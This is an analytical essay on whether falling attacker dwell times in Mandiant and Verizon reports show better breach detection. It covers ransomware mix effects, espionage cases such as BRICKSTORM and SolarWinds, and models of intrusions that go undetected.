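Sceptics first argue that the best intruders are the least likely to be found, because they have the resources to study a target's defences and work in places those defences don't monitor. The intruders who used BRICKSTORM, for example, hid it on network appliances, and their long stays are known only from the cases that somebody discovered. Nobody can count undiscovered intrusions, so the claim can't be checked directly, but it would be odd if skill and money didn't help intruders stay hidden.

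Many victims learn of an intrusion only because somebody else tells them. Windows IR quotes a figure of 69% for the organisations in Mandiant's 2015 report, and cites a report from the security firm Trustwave in which 81% of companies had not detected the breach themselves. Victims have improved since then, but in almost half of Mandiant's 2025 cases somebody else still told the victim before its own detection had worked. The police or a security firm can warn a victim only if they happen to know about the intrusion, perhaps because the attacker reused a server they were watching. If a careful attacker gives outsiders nothing to notice, the victim may never find out.

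The last premise is that copying a file can't be undone. An outage stops doing harm when the service comes back, but an expelled spy still has the files he copied.

These premises lead to two conclusions, and a person could accept one without the other. The first two premises imply that good figures are no evidence of safety from the strongest attackers. Suppose an AI developer catches 40 criminals in a year, with a median time to detect of two hours, while a foreign intelligence service copies its model weights unnoticed. The developer's figures for the year would be the same if the theft had never happened. The premise about copying implies that detection after the theft comes too late, even if the company measures it perfectly. A developer who accepts both conclusions will put prevention first by giving fewer people and machines access to the weights and making the weights harder to reach.

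The critics of averaging and the sceptic disagree about whether better-built measures would help. If a company had recorded a million intrusions, its averages would hardly move by chance and most of the statistical objection would disappear, but the spies would still be missing from its records. If it instead knew of every intrusion but had only ten a year, its records would include the spies, but its mean would still jump whenever a 400-day case turned up. Pooling and better averages address only the statistical problem. The sceptic would need evidence that doesn't depend on intruders being caught, and red teams could provide some of it.

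Windows IR, written by a man who investigates break-ins, rejects the old saying that attackers need to succeed only once while defenders must succeed every time. It argues that an intruder who gets past the first barrier keeps leaving evidence, which gives the defender many more chances to catch him. In Mandiant's cases, consultants found traces that the victims had missed, and the writer is sure that the victims' own administrators could have found them if they had looked. In one of his own investigations, the trail led back to a phishing email that had arrived 21 months earlier.

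That is a good argument against victims who weren't looking, but a weaker one against the sceptic, because consultants arrive after somebody has raised the alarm, and an intruder is much easier to find once you know there is one. The cases show that these intruders could be found once someone was searching for them, but not how many others would survive a search. The author himself describes investigations in which the evidence went back two years or more and his team never found out how the intruder first got in.

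His other point, that prevention fails too, is harder for the sceptic to answer. He argues that as long as people are involved, an attacker will eventually get in. Defenders of these metrics can add that the strongest attackers are as much a problem for measures of prevention as for dwell times, because a company's count of blocked attacks leaves out the attack that got through unnoticed.

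## Whether falling dwell times show better detection

Mandiant's median dwell time fell from 416 days in 2011 to 10 days in 2023, and a fall that large can't be due to chance. Kutscher (2022) concluded in *M-Trends 2022* that organisations were detecting attacks faster. That is the natural reading, but any of three other changes in those years could have lowered the median even if victims got no better at finding intruders. Ransomware, which victims discover when the attackers demand payment, became more common. Police forces and security firms warned more victims. Mandiant's clients differed from one year to the next.

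### The series from 2011 to 2025

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) has the whole series up to 2024. In the 2025 row below, the medians by detection source are those Help Net Security reported, and the rest comes from the next edition of M-Trends. All medians are in days.

| Year | All cases | Victim found it | Outsider reported it | Share that victims found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
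| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | about 9 | 25 | 52% |

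The years are Mandiant's reporting periods, which don't always match calendar years. "2020" runs from October 2019 to September 2020, and "2021" runs from October 2020 to December 2021. Up to 2024, the fourth column also includes cases in which the attacker told the victim, usually with a ransom note.

Mandiant's own table shows the median rising from 99 days in 2016 to 101 in 2017, so its 2025 report is wrong to call the rise from 10 days to 11 in 2024 the first increase since it began publishing M-Trends in 2010. ITWeb called the 2017 figure "pretty much unchanged" at the time, and the same could be said of the 2024 figure. The rise to 14 days in 2025 is harder to dismiss, because it is the second in a row and puts the median 40% above its 2023 low.

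### The fall before 2020

Ransomware explains little of the early fall in dwell times. It made up 14% of Mandiant's cases in 2019. Even if every one of those cases was shorter than every other case, the median of the remaining 86% would fall at about the 57th percentile of all cases. In Mandiant's breakdown for 2019, 69.9% of cases lasted six months or less, so the median without ransomware was at most six months, less than half of the 416 days of 2011.

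Outside parties probably account for much of the early fall in dwell time. Between 2012 and 2014 the median fell from 243 days to 205, but the share of intrusions that victims found themselves also fell, from 37% to 31%. In eWeek's *Breach Detection Time Is Dropping, FireEye Finds* (2015), Mandiant's Ryan Kazanciyan credits the FBI with the growing number of notifications, as it had become more involved in telling American companies they had been hacked. He adds that card companies such as Visa and MasterCard were often the first to detect breaches at retailers, because they noticed the fraud.

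The evidence for better detection is strongest between 2014 and 2017. The share of intrusions that victims found themselves doubled from 31% to 62%, and the median dwell time halved from 205 days to 101. Victims tend to find intrusions sooner than outsiders report them, so finding a larger share would lower the median even though victims didn't become much faster. Their own median was 56 days in 2015 and 57.5 in 2017. Mandiant may also have gained clients with better security teams, which would have had the same effect on the figures.

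Better detection can also raise the median dwell time. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the median rose from 102 days to 175 in 2017. According to ITWeb, Mandiant attributed the rise to police forces expanding their notification programmes, which uncovered attacks that had begun long before. Many of the attackers were still active when the police notified the victims. Without the police's work, many of those intrusions might have stayed out of the statistics, and the regional median would have been lower.

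### How much of the 2020 fall ransomware explains

The median dwell time fell from 56 days in 2019 to 24 in 2020. Mandiant named better detection as one factor and the surge in ransomware as a "major factor", according to SecurityWeek's *Breaches Detected Faster, But Ransomware Surge a Major Factor*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that ransomware rose from 14% of investigations to 25%, and that 78% of the ransomware cases in 2020 lasted 30 days or less, compared with 44% of the others.

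Had the mix of cases stayed as it was in 2019, and had each type ended as quickly as it did in 2020, the share of cases lasting 30 days or less would have been

0.14 × 78% + 0.86 × 44% = 48.8%

With the actual mix of 2020, the share is

0.25 × 78% + 0.75 × 44% = 52.5%

This matches the share in Mandiant's own breakdown for 2020. The equivalent share in 2019 was 40.7%.

| | Ransomware share | Cases lasting 30 days or less |
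|---|---|---|
| 2019, actual | 14% | 40.7% |
| 2019 mix at 2020 speeds | 14% | 48.8% |
| 2020, actual | 25% | 52.5% |

The share rose by 11.8 percentage points. The change in mix accounts for 3.7 of them, about a third, and the other 8.1 arose because cases of the same type were shorter than the year before.

This split uses the 2020 speeds for ransomware and other cases, and Mandiant's 2019 figures for the two types may have been different. Even so, the change in mix could explain at most just under two thirds of the overall change. In 2019, 40.7% of all cases lasted 30 days or less, so if every ransomware case had done so, only 31% of the other cases could have. At those rates, raising ransomware's share by 11 points would have added 7.6 points to the overall percentage.

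The medians point the same way. In 2020 the median was 5 days for ransomware and 45 for everything else. The 2019 median of 56 days already included some ransomware, so the median of the other cases that year was probably higher still. It therefore fell by at least 11 days, or a fifth, without any help from the mix. That is a real fall, but a much smaller one than the headline suggests. (Weighting the two medians by their shares gives 35 days, not the actual 24, because medians can't be combined that way. Shares of cases can, which is why the calculation above uses them.)

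Defenders also can't claim all of the 8.1 points. A ransomware gang that works faster has a shorter dwell time even if nobody looks harder for it. Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate* lists better detection, new policies and bigger security budgets as possible causes, but the published figures don't separate their effects from the effect of faster attacks.

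The regional medians are weaker evidence of better detection than the global one. In the Americas, the median fell from 60 days to 17, and more than 27% of cases involved ransomware. It rose from 54 days to 66 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and from 54 to 76 in the Asia-Pacific region, where ransomware cases became less common. If better tools had been the main cause of the global fall, the median should have fallen in all three regions, because companies everywhere can buy much the same products. The global median of 24 days is so close to the median for the Americas that most of Mandiant's cases must have come from that region.

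### After 2020

SecurityWeek's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact* suggests that successful ransomware attacks may explain more of the decline in median dwell time than better defences do. This explanation fits 2020 fairly well but not the next two years.

| Year | Ransomware share | Cases lasting 30 days or less | Median (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14% | 40.7% | 56 |
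| 2020 | 25% | 52.5% | 24 |
| 2021 | 23–25% | 55.1% | 21 |
| 2022 | 18% | 58.0% | 16 |
| 2023 | 23% | 66.0% | 10 |
| 2024 | 21% | 62.7% | 11 |

Median dwell time fell by a third between 2020 and 2022, even though ransomware's share of cases fell from 25% to 18%, which should have raised the median. Dark Reading reports that the median for cases without ransomware fell from 45 days to 36 in 2021.

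The whole improvement between 2020 and 2022 came from intrusions that outsiders reported, where the median dwell time fell from 73 days to 19. For intrusions that victims found themselves, the median rose from 12 days to 13, and the share of intrusions they found fell from 59% to 37%. The police and security firms may have become faster at warning victims. Attackers who steal data and demand money without locking any files may also have announced themselves more often, and their attacks don't count as ransomware.

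Figures for 2025 suggest that many of the attackers who announce their intrusions don't use ransomware. Ransomware made up 13% of cases, and attackers announced the intrusion in 44% of those, or about 6% of all cases. Attackers announced 14% of all cases, so more than half of the announcements came from intrusions without ransomware. Excluding ransomware from the statistics therefore doesn't exclude every intrusion that the attacker announced.

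In 2023 median dwell time fell from 16 days to 10, and ransomware's share of cases rose back to 23%. Security Boulevard's *Reading the Mandiant M-Trends 2024* (2024) says detection improved because "the attacker helped a bit more". The median for ransomware cases also fell, from nine days to five. Nick Richard of Mandiant, quoted by TechTarget, thought this might mean attackers were speeding up to get ahead of defenders.

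Growth in ransomware explains only part of the 2023 change. The share of cases lasting 30 days or less rose by 8 points. Ransomware's larger share of cases could have added at most 2.6 of those points, even if every ransomware case had ended within 30 days. Nearly all of the rise came from cases lasting between 8 and 30 days, which went from 16% to 22.7%, while cases of a week or less went only from 42% to 43.3%. The median ransomware case lasted five days, so more ransomware would mostly have added to the shorter group. Victims also found more of the intrusions themselves that year (46%, up from 37%), and found them sooner (9 days, down from 13). Google Cloud had some reason to call the 2023 figure a win for defenders, though it added that Mandiant's red teams need only five to seven days on average to reach their objectives.

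The longest cases also became rarer. The share of Mandiant's cases that had lasted more than a year fell from 19% in 2018 to 7.5% in 2024. Even if there had been no ransomware in 2018 and no ransomware case in 2024 had lasted a year, diluting the old cases with 21% ransomware would have lowered the share only to 15%. Earlier detection could explain the remaining 7.5 points, about two thirds of the fall, but it could also be that some long intrusions are now better hidden and never reach Mandiant.

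### Different clients, different trends

The median dwell time reported by Sophos, a security company that also investigates break-ins, rose from 11 days in 2020 to 15 in 2021, while Mandiant's fell from 24 to 21 over roughly the same period. Sophos attributed its rise to initial access brokers, criminals who break into a network, hold the access quietly and sell it to other criminals. Its customers with 250 employees or fewer had an average dwell time of about 51 days. A general improvement in detection should have lowered both firms' medians, so each figure more likely reflects mainly the firm's own clients and the criminals who attack them.

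The mix of Mandiant's clients has also changed. High-tech companies, for instance, rose from 10.6% of its investigations in 2024 to 17% in 2025. Without dwell times for each industry, outsiders can't tell how this affected the median.

A single campaign can also make up a large share of a year's cases. In 2021, 17% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated began with a compromised supplier, and 86% of these were connected to SolarWinds, a software company whose updates attackers had tampered with. That campaign therefore accounted for about 15% of the year's cases. Its victims' dwell times depended heavily on when somebody discovered the tampering, which had little to do with how well each victim monitored its own network.

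### What counts as an external report

Relabelling who found an intrusion can change the median dwell time for each detection source, but it can't change the overall median, because every case stays in the count. Mandiant long counted a ransom note as an external notification, like a call from the police. When the median for externally reported intrusions fell from 73 days to 28 in 2021, SecurityWeek pointed out that ransom notes would explain some of the drop. The median for intrusions that victims detected themselves rose from 12 days to 18 that year.

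The 2025 report keeps the old category but also splits it in two. For 2024 it gives these medians:

| Who told the victim | Median dwell time |
|---|---|
| Any outsider, including the attacker | 11 days |
| An outside body, such as the police or a security firm | 26 days |
| The attacker | 5 days |

A reader could take either 11 or 26 days as the external median for 2024. Kutscher's (2025) summary of the report, *M-Trends 2025*, gives only the split figures, 26 and 5 days. The effect on the long-run trend is smaller. The external median was 320 days in 2015, so even the higher figure of 26 days is a fall of more than 90%.

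Whether the external median includes cases that attackers announced matters much more for 2025. Help Net Security reports an external median of 25 days, "up from 11 days in 2024". That comparison is correct if the 25 includes those cases. If it covers only reports from outside bodies, the matching 2024 figure is 26 days, and the median fell by one day.

The overall median slightly supports the first reading. It rose by three days even though victims found a larger share of the intrusions and found them a little sooner, which would be odd if external cases had hardly changed. But the attackers' notes may also have come later than before. In one 2025 campaign, criminals tricked employees over the phone into giving them access to company data, and the extortion notes arrived only afterwards. Later notes would raise the overall median even if the police and security firms were as quick as ever.

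### Why the median rose in 2025

Mandiant gives two somewhat different explanations for the rise to 14 days. Kutscher thinks it "likely reflects growing sophistication" in evading defences, which means that intruders of the same kind have become harder to find. In its executive edition, Mandiant attributes the rise to the number of espionage and North Korean IT worker cases, both of which had a median of 122 days. That explanation depends on the mix of cases, so it would hold even if no intruder had become better at hiding.

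Dwell time is an odd fit for the North Korean cases because the workers get access by being hired under false identities, so there may be no break-in for security software to detect. Mandiant classes these workers as insiders. It investigated few such cases before 2024, when insiders accounted for 5% of the intrusions whose starting point it could identify. Adding a new type of case with long dwell times raises the median even if detection of every older type stays the same.

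Neither explanation includes the fall in ransomware's share of cases from 21% to 13%. A rough estimate suggests that this alone could have produced most of the rise. In 2024, half of all cases had ended by day 11 and 62.7% by day 30, so about two thirds of a percentage point of cases ended per day in between. If ransomware cases were 25 points more likely than others to end by day 11 (in 2020 the gap at day 30 was 34 points), the 8-point fall in their share would lower the share of all cases that ended by day 11 by 2 points. It would then take up to three more days for half of all cases to end.

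This overlaps with Mandiant's explanation, since a year with less ransomware has a larger share of everything else, including espionage. People who discount the earlier fall because of ransomware should therefore discount the 2025 rise for the same reason. Victims found more intrusions themselves in 2025, and found them slightly faster, even though the headline figure rose.

### Discovery times in the DBIR

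Verizon's DBIR has reported discovery times as the share of breaches that took months or longer to discover. That share fell from 68% in the 2018 edition to 56% in the 2019 edition. Verizon's contributors and their caseloads change from year to year, so the drop may not reflect faster detection.

Ransomware distorts a figure like this much more in the DBIR than in M-Trends. It was involved in 48% of breaches in the 2026 DBIR, compared with 13% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Suppose that 5% of ransomware breaches and 60% of other breaches take months to discover, and that neither rate ever changes. If ransomware's share of breaches rose from 10% to 48%, the share of all breaches that take months to discover would fall from about 55% to 34%. Someone who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that companies had become much better at detection.

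An overall median from Verizon's DBIR would be even more misleading. Ransomware accounts for 48% of its breaches, and if all of those came to light sooner than the rest, the median would fall at about the 4th percentile of the breaches without ransomware. With Mandiant's 13% ransomware share, it would fall at about the 43rd percentile, which is near the middle. The DBIR median would mostly show how soon ransomware gangs send their demands, so Verizon would also need to publish one for breaches without ransomware.

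## How long state intrusions last and what the median does with them

Dwell times tend to be short for ransomware gangs and long for government spies. A spy usually wants information that keeps arriving, such as an official's email or each new version of a company's source code, so he benefits from every month he goes unnoticed. Kutscher saw the two kinds of attacker diverge in 2025, with criminal groups seeking immediate impact and espionage groups seeking lasting access.

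### The figures for 2025

| Cases in 2025 | Figure | Days |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker announced the intrusion | Median | 7 |
| The victim found it | Median | 9 |
| All cases | Median | 14 |
| An outside body reported it | Median | 26 |
| Espionage | Median | 122 |
| North Korean IT workers | Median | 122 |
| BRICKSTORM | Mean | 393 |

The medians come from the full edition of Mandiant's M-Trends 2026. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Another BRICKSTORM*, calculated the mean for intrusions with the BRICKSTORM backdoor, which they attribute to hackers with suspected links to China. Warnings from outside bodies such as the police also took 26 days in 2024, so slower warnings probably don't explain the rise in the overall median.

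The two medians of 122 days describe very different cases. The North Korean workers are hired under false identities and earn money for their government. Mandiant counts this employment fraud among the ways intruders make money, so sorting cases by motive would put a state operation among the criminal ones. In several cases the worker stayed for more than a year. An employer has little reason to investigate an employee who does his job, so the worker's dwell time may depend partly on how long the job lasts.

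Mandiant classed 16% of attacker groups, or threat clusters, as espionage in 2025. This is a share of clusters, not of victims, and one cluster may break into thirty companies. SecurityWeek describes a cluster as malicious activity that analysts can't yet tie to a known group, so one group can count twice if it changes its tools. Another 43% of the clusters had neither an espionage nor a financial label, and some of them may have been spies too.

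### What a median does with a long stay

The investigations behind M-Trends 2022 had a median dwell time of 21 days. Mandiant reports that 8% of them nevertheless lasted more than a year, and that half of those, or 4% of the total, lasted more than 700 days. (SecurityWeek's article turned "more than a year" into "more than a year and a half".) These long cases alone add at least this much to the mean:

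0.04 × 365 + 0.04 × 700 = 42.6 days

The mean was therefore at least 43 days, twice the median, even if victims found all the other intrusions on the day they began. Going by SecurityWeek's wording, the minimum would be 50 days. If the long cases had lasted ten times as long, the mean would have been at least 426 days, but the median would still have been 21 days.

Mandiant publishes the spread of its cases as well as the median.

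| Dwell time | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week or less | 37.4% | 45.1% | 41.5% |
| 8 to 30 days | 17.7% | 17.6% | 20.1% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 26.2% | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| 6 months to 1 year | 10.7% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| 1 to 5 years | 7.8% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| 5 years or more | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Between 2024 and 2025 the median rose from 11 days to 14, but the share of cases longer than six months fell from 13.4% to 11.6%. Someone who looked only at the median would have concluded that long stays were getting worse. Mandiant attributes the rise to espionage and North Korean workers. The table is consistent with this, because a typical case of either kind lasts about four months and the share of cases lasting from 31 days to six months grew.

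The published share of cases in each of these bands also gives a wide range for the 2025 mean, from 45 days if every case ended on the first day of its band to more than 180 days if every case lasted until the last. The 5.8% of cases in the band from one to five years account for most of the difference.

The mean for the whole set is at least 3.2 times the median. BRICKSTORM's 393 days is a mean and the 122 days for espionage is a median, so the two aren't directly comparable. If the ratio is also 3.2 for espionage cases, their mean is about 390 days, and the BRICKSTORM intruders may have stayed no longer than other spies do on average.

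A median can also rank two groups the wrong way round. Mandiant breaks down the 2021 cases by region.

| Region | Median dwell time | Share lasting more than three years | Least that these cases add to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 21 days | 13% | 142 days |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 48 days | 5.5% | 60 days |

Median dwell time in the Asia-Pacific region was less than half that in the other region, but the share of intrusions that had lasted over three years was more than twice as high. Ransomware partly explains this, because it made up 38% of cases there and 17% in the other region, and its short stays lowered the median without reducing the number of long intrusions. Mandiant commented that intrusions in the region that escape detection at the start can remain undetected for a very long time. These regional shares may rest on few cases, but a board that used the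 two medians to decide where to spend would still have chosen wrongly.

### How intruders stay unnoticed for a year

Intruders manage long stays mostly by working where the victim collects little telemetry. Edge devices suit this because they rarely run detection software, and Yoder and colleagues add that companies often leave such appliances out of their inventories and central logs. They found BRICKSTORM on appliances from several manufacturers but never on a Windows computer, although a Windows version exists. An intruder on a network device can also use the device's own traffic-recording function to collect passwords as they pass through. According to Kutscher, some groups gathered intelligence this way without needing to move on to workstations or servers.

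Hypervisors, the software that runs many simulated computers (virtual machines) on one physical machine, are another blind spot. In at least two BRICKSTORM cases, the intruders used the hypervisor's management system to clone important servers, including those that hold a network's passwords. They could then read the clones' disks like any other files. They never switched the clones on, so the security software installed on them never ran. In one log that Yoder and colleagues reproduce, the intruder requested, received and deleted a clone within half an hour.

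Most of these intruders' movements look like ordinary administration. They log in with real passwords, which they may have captured on an edge device or taken from the victim's password vault. They use the same tools as administrators, a practice known as "living off the land". Software that looks for known malware has little to find, so an analyst has to notice that a valid password is being used from an unexpected machine.

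Afterwards the intruders remove their traces. In one case they took under 13 minutes to create an account, use it to install the backdoor and delete the account. In several others they removed the backdoor, and investigators learned of it only because old backups still contained a copy.

They also prepare for discovery. The intruders typically worked through one BRICKSTORM backdoor and kept two or more on other appliances in reserve. At one victim, they installed another after the investigation had started and set it to stay dormant until a date months away. A company in that position could easily record the intruder as removed and stop measuring its response time while the intruder still had access. These groups also use different servers and different copies of the malware for each victim, so one victim's discovery is less useful for finding the next.

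Intruders who work this way still leave evidence. The management system recorded the cloning, which mostly happened between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, and an appliance logging in to an employee's desktop is unusual enough to investigate. Yoder and colleagues recommend searching for this kind of behaviour because lists of known malicious files and addresses go out of date quickly. Victims can find it only if they keep the logs and search them.

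### Four state intrusions

| Intrusion | Start | Discovery | Who found it | What the intruders took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRICKSTORM | Often unknown, on average 393 days before detection | Mandiant's cases from March 2025 | Some victims, by scanning their backups | Email, source code, passwords |
| SolarWinds | September 2019 | December 2020 | FireEye, another victim | FireEye's testing tools, US government email |
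| Volt Typhoon | 2019 or earlier in the longest cases | Made public in May 2023 | Microsoft and US agencies | Password databases, plans of industrial equipment |
| Storm-0558 | 15 May 2023 | 15 June 2023 | US State Department | About 60,000 State Department emails, and mail from other victims |

The victims of the BRICKSTORM intrusions were mainly law firms, technology companies, outsourcing companies and online software providers. The intruders read the mailboxes of selected people, including developers, system administrators and staff who worked on matters of interest to China. They also logged in to internal code stores and downloaded whole repositories. They used some victims to reach others. In one case Mandiant describes, they moved from a software provider to two of its customers, a US legal organisation and a US government body, and looked for files on national security and international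 trade.

The average of 393 days is probably too low as an account of these victims, because many of the intrusions had outlasted the logs.

Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds, which makes network management software, and hid a backdoor in its updates. By the company's timeline, the intruders first got in on 4 September 2019, and SolarWinds learned of it 465 days later, on 12 December 2020, from FireEye, the security firm that then owned Mandiant. FireEye was investigating a break-in on its own network, which it had noticed when somebody registered a second phone to an employee's account. SolarWinds's chief executive later said that the intruders had been scouting the company as early as January 2019. If that counts as the start, the dwell time is almost two years.

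For SolarWinds's customers, dwell time starts with the tampered updates, which went out from 26 March 2020. FireEye published its findings on 13 December, so a customer that installed the first update immediately had a dwell time of at most 262 days. In M-Trends 2022, Mandiant noted a spike in stays of about this length, with 20% of cases lasting between 90 and 300 days. It suggested that victims had missed these intruders until they did something more damaging. The SolarWinds compromise probably explains part of the spike, since it accounted for about 15% of the cases in which Mandiant could tell how the intruders got in, and most of those would have fallen in that range. The median still fell that year, from 24 days to 21, so the campaign doesn't show up in the headline figure.

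Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state group that broke into American communications, energy, transport and water companies. In February 2024 US agencies and their foreign partners said in a joint advisory that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. They judged that it kept this access so that it could disrupt these services in a crisis. Intruders who want to stay have to keep collecting passwords because passwords change, and at one organisation the group had probably copied the network's password database from three servers over four years.

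Dwell times are public for only a few individual Volt Typhoon victims, including an electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. In November 2023, the FBI alerted the utility to intruders its own staff had not noticed. The security firm Dragos found that they had been in the network for more than 300 days and had collected information on the utility's operating procedures and the layout of its grid.

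**Storm-0558.** State intruders don't always go undetected for long. Storm-0558, another Chinese group, obtained a Microsoft key for signing login credentials and used it to forge access to the email of 22 organisations. The US Cyber Safety Review Board dated the first access to 15 May 2023, and the State Department discovered it 31 days later. The department's security team had written its own rule to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The rule relied on a type of log that Microsoft then supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence, so equally good analysts at an organisation without that licence could have missed the intrusion.

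The case is evidence that state spies can be caught quickly, since a victim with the right log and somebody watching it found a capable group within weeks. But the 31 days are counted from when the group opened the first mailbox, and the operation began earlier, with the theft of the key. Microsoft had made the key in 2016 and told the Board that it didn't know how or when the group got it, so the dwell time for that part of the intrusion is unknown.

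State intrusions are sometimes discovered by chance rather than through the victim's own monitoring or an outside warning. M-Trends 2022 describes a criminal group that installed cryptocurrency-mining software on its victims' servers, and the investigation found two state groups in the same networks. SecurityWeek quotes Mandiant's Scott Runnells as saying that it isn't uncommon to be called in for a noisy miner and find a stealthier intruder as well. In such a case, the spies' dwell time ends because the criminals were careless, and without them the spies might have stayed for years.

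### Whether a separate espionage figure is enough

Mandiant publishes a separate median for espionage, which addresses much of this criticism. At 122 days, it is almost nine times as long as the 14-day figure. A company that fears a foreign intelligence service can use it as a clearly better reference and ignore the ransomware cases. The shares by length of stay also help. The reliability of the espionage median depends on how many cases it covers and how similar they are.

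Mandiant doesn't state the number of cases with these medians, but its percentages allow a rough estimate. The smallest number of investigations that fits all 17 industry shares and all six dwell-time bands for 2025 is 412. If that is the true total, 25 cases lasted longer than a year, and one of them lasted at least five years. Mandiant found BRICKSTORM in 1.2% of its investigations, which would be five cases. The mean of 393 days dates from September and may cover a slightly different set of cases, but it is probably based on only a few, so a single three-year intrusion could have changed it by months.

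The North Korean median can't rest on many cases either. Insiders were the entry route in 6% of the investigations where Mandiant could identify the route, and most of those insiders were North Korean workers, so there were at most about 26 North Korean cases. The number of espionage cases can only be guessed, but it would be about 66 if spies' share of the cases matched their 16% share of the clusters.

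Results from small samples can vary a lot by chance. Suppose dwell times within each group follow the lognormal distribution discussed earlier, with a mean 3.2 times the median, as in the lower limit for all cases.

| Group | Cases assumed | Published median | Range that chance alone allows (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | 66 | 122 days | 77 to 194 days |
| North Korean IT workers | 25 | 122 days | 58 to 258 days |

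The exact limits depend on these assumptions, but the ranges are wide under any reasonable ones. An espionage median of 90 or 170 days next year would, on its own, be weak evidence that spies have become easier or harder to find. The two 122-day figures match by coincidence, and the underlying values could easily be months apart.

Espionage also covers at least two ways of working, a problem that more cases would not fix. Volt Typhoon's access was useful only while it lasted, whereas Storm-0558 could benefit from the first hour, because each mailbox it copied was useful even if it then lost access. Mandiant's 2025 cases include both types. After SAP, the business software company, issued a fix for a serious flaw in April, several suspected Chinese espionage clusters used the flaw to break into companies that hadn't installed the fix. Mandiant saw them only establish a foothold and look around.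 Public warnings about a flaw like this prompt companies to search for intruders, so many of these break-ins were probably short. There was no similar publicity to prompt a search for the BRICKSTORM intruders, who were on unmonitored appliances.

Ten invented espionage cases, in days, show what a median does with such a mixture:

10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 214, 300, 400, 500, 600

The median is 122 days, halfway between 30 and 214, but no stay in the list was close to that length. Half the intruders were gone within a month, and the others stayed for seven months or more. The median is also unstable because it falls in the gap between the two types. Replacing the 600-day case with another short one would lower it to between 25 and 30 days, and replacing the ten-day case with a 700-day one would raise it to 257. Mandiant's real cases are unlikely to split this neatly, but nobody outside the company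 can tell how close they come without knowing the spread of the espionage cases.

A company that wants to use the espionage median therefore has to decide which kind of spy it is worried about. The median of 122 days is probably too optimistic for a spy who wants to read the company's email for years. If the spy wants only one file, the median matters much less than how long he needs to reach that file.

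The label "espionage" may also distort the figure. Investigators infer a motive partly from what the intruder does, such as which mailboxes he opens and which files he copies. A spy removed on the first day may not have done anything that distinguishes him from a thief, so his case may be recorded as having no known motive. If that happens often, the espionage median leaves out some of the defenders' best results and overstates how long detected spies last. Leaving out state intrusions that nobody has found would have the opposite effect.

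## Intrusions that nobody has found

Dwell time ends at detection, so the statistics leave out intrusions that nobody has detected. An undetected spy who has been reading a company's email since 2021 isn't counted in the 14-day median for 2025. If somebody finds him in 2027, that year's figures will include a dwell time of six years.

A simple model can show how such missing cases distort the figures, and several methods give partial estimates of how many cases are missing.

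### How a case goes missing

In the invented intrusion at the software company, the attacker got in on 2 March and an alert revealed the attack on 22 March, so the dwell time was 20 days. A small change to the story would have kept the case out of the statistics or made its dwell time wrong.

Without the alert, the attacker might have stayed for the rest of the year. An intrusion that is still running can enter a later year's statistics if somebody finds it.

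The intruder might also have copied the files on 12 March, deleted his tools and left for good, unnoticed. The company could then no longer catch him in its network, and it would soon delete the logs that held traces of him. Such an intrusion will probably never be included in the statistics.

Or the alert comes as before, but the attacker has wiped all traces from before 15 March. The company knows about the intrusion but can't date its start. Analysts either leave the case out of the average or count from the earliest surviving trace, which gives a dwell time of seven days instead of 20.

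### A model of the missing cases

Assume that on every day of an intrusion the defender has the same small chance, d, of detecting the intruder, and the intruder has the same small chance, e, of finishing his work and leaving unseen. The intrusion ends when either happens, so the chance that it ends on any given day is about d + e. Detection accounts for this share of the endings:

share detected = d / (d + e)

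An intrusion with a daily chance d + e of ending lasts 1 / (d + e) days on average. The odds that detection rather than departure ends it are the same on day 3 as on day 300, so detected intrusions last as long on average as those that end unseen:

mean dwell time of detected intrusions = 1 / (d + e)

Suppose intruders leave on their own at a rate e of 0.01 per day, so that an undisturbed intruder stays for 100 days on average, and the defender detects them at a rate d of 0.0025 per day. The defender then detects 20% of intrusions, after 80 days on average. If budget cuts halve d, the number detected out of every 1,000 intrusions falls from 200 to 111, while the published average dwell time rises only from 80 to 89 days.

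| Chance of detection per day (d) | Share detected | Mean dwell time of detected intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 50 days |
| 0.5% | 33% | 67 days |
| 0.25% | 20% | 80 days |
| 0.125% | 11% | 89 days |
| 0.01% | 1% | 99 days |

The mean can't exceed 100 days however bad detection becomes, because few intruders stay long enough to be caught much later. A defender who catches 1 intruder in 100 reports a mean only 19 days longer than one who catches 20 in 100. A company that detects ten intrusions a year couldn't tell these two cases apart, because chance alone would typically move its mean by about 25 days.

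A change in the attackers' behaviour can distort the figure even more. If d stays at 0.0025 but intruders finish twice as fast, so that e is 0.02, the share detected again falls from 20% to 11%, while the mean dwell time drops from 80 days to 44. A board would take that drop as an improvement, even though more intruders escaped detection.

A mean of 80 days determines only the sum of d and e, which is 0.0125. The mean is the same whether the defender catches every intruder (d = 0.0125, e = 0) or only one in a thousand.

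### What changes without the assumptions

The model treats all intruders alike, but some are much easier to notice than others. Suppose half of 1,000 intruders are noisy, with a 10% chance of detection per day, and half are quiet, with a 0.05% chance. Both kinds still leave at a rate of 1% a day.

| | Noisy intruders detected | Quiet intruders detected | Mean dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender can see both kinds | 455 of 500 | 24 of 500 | 13 days |
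| Defender can no longer see quiet ones | 455 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 9 days |

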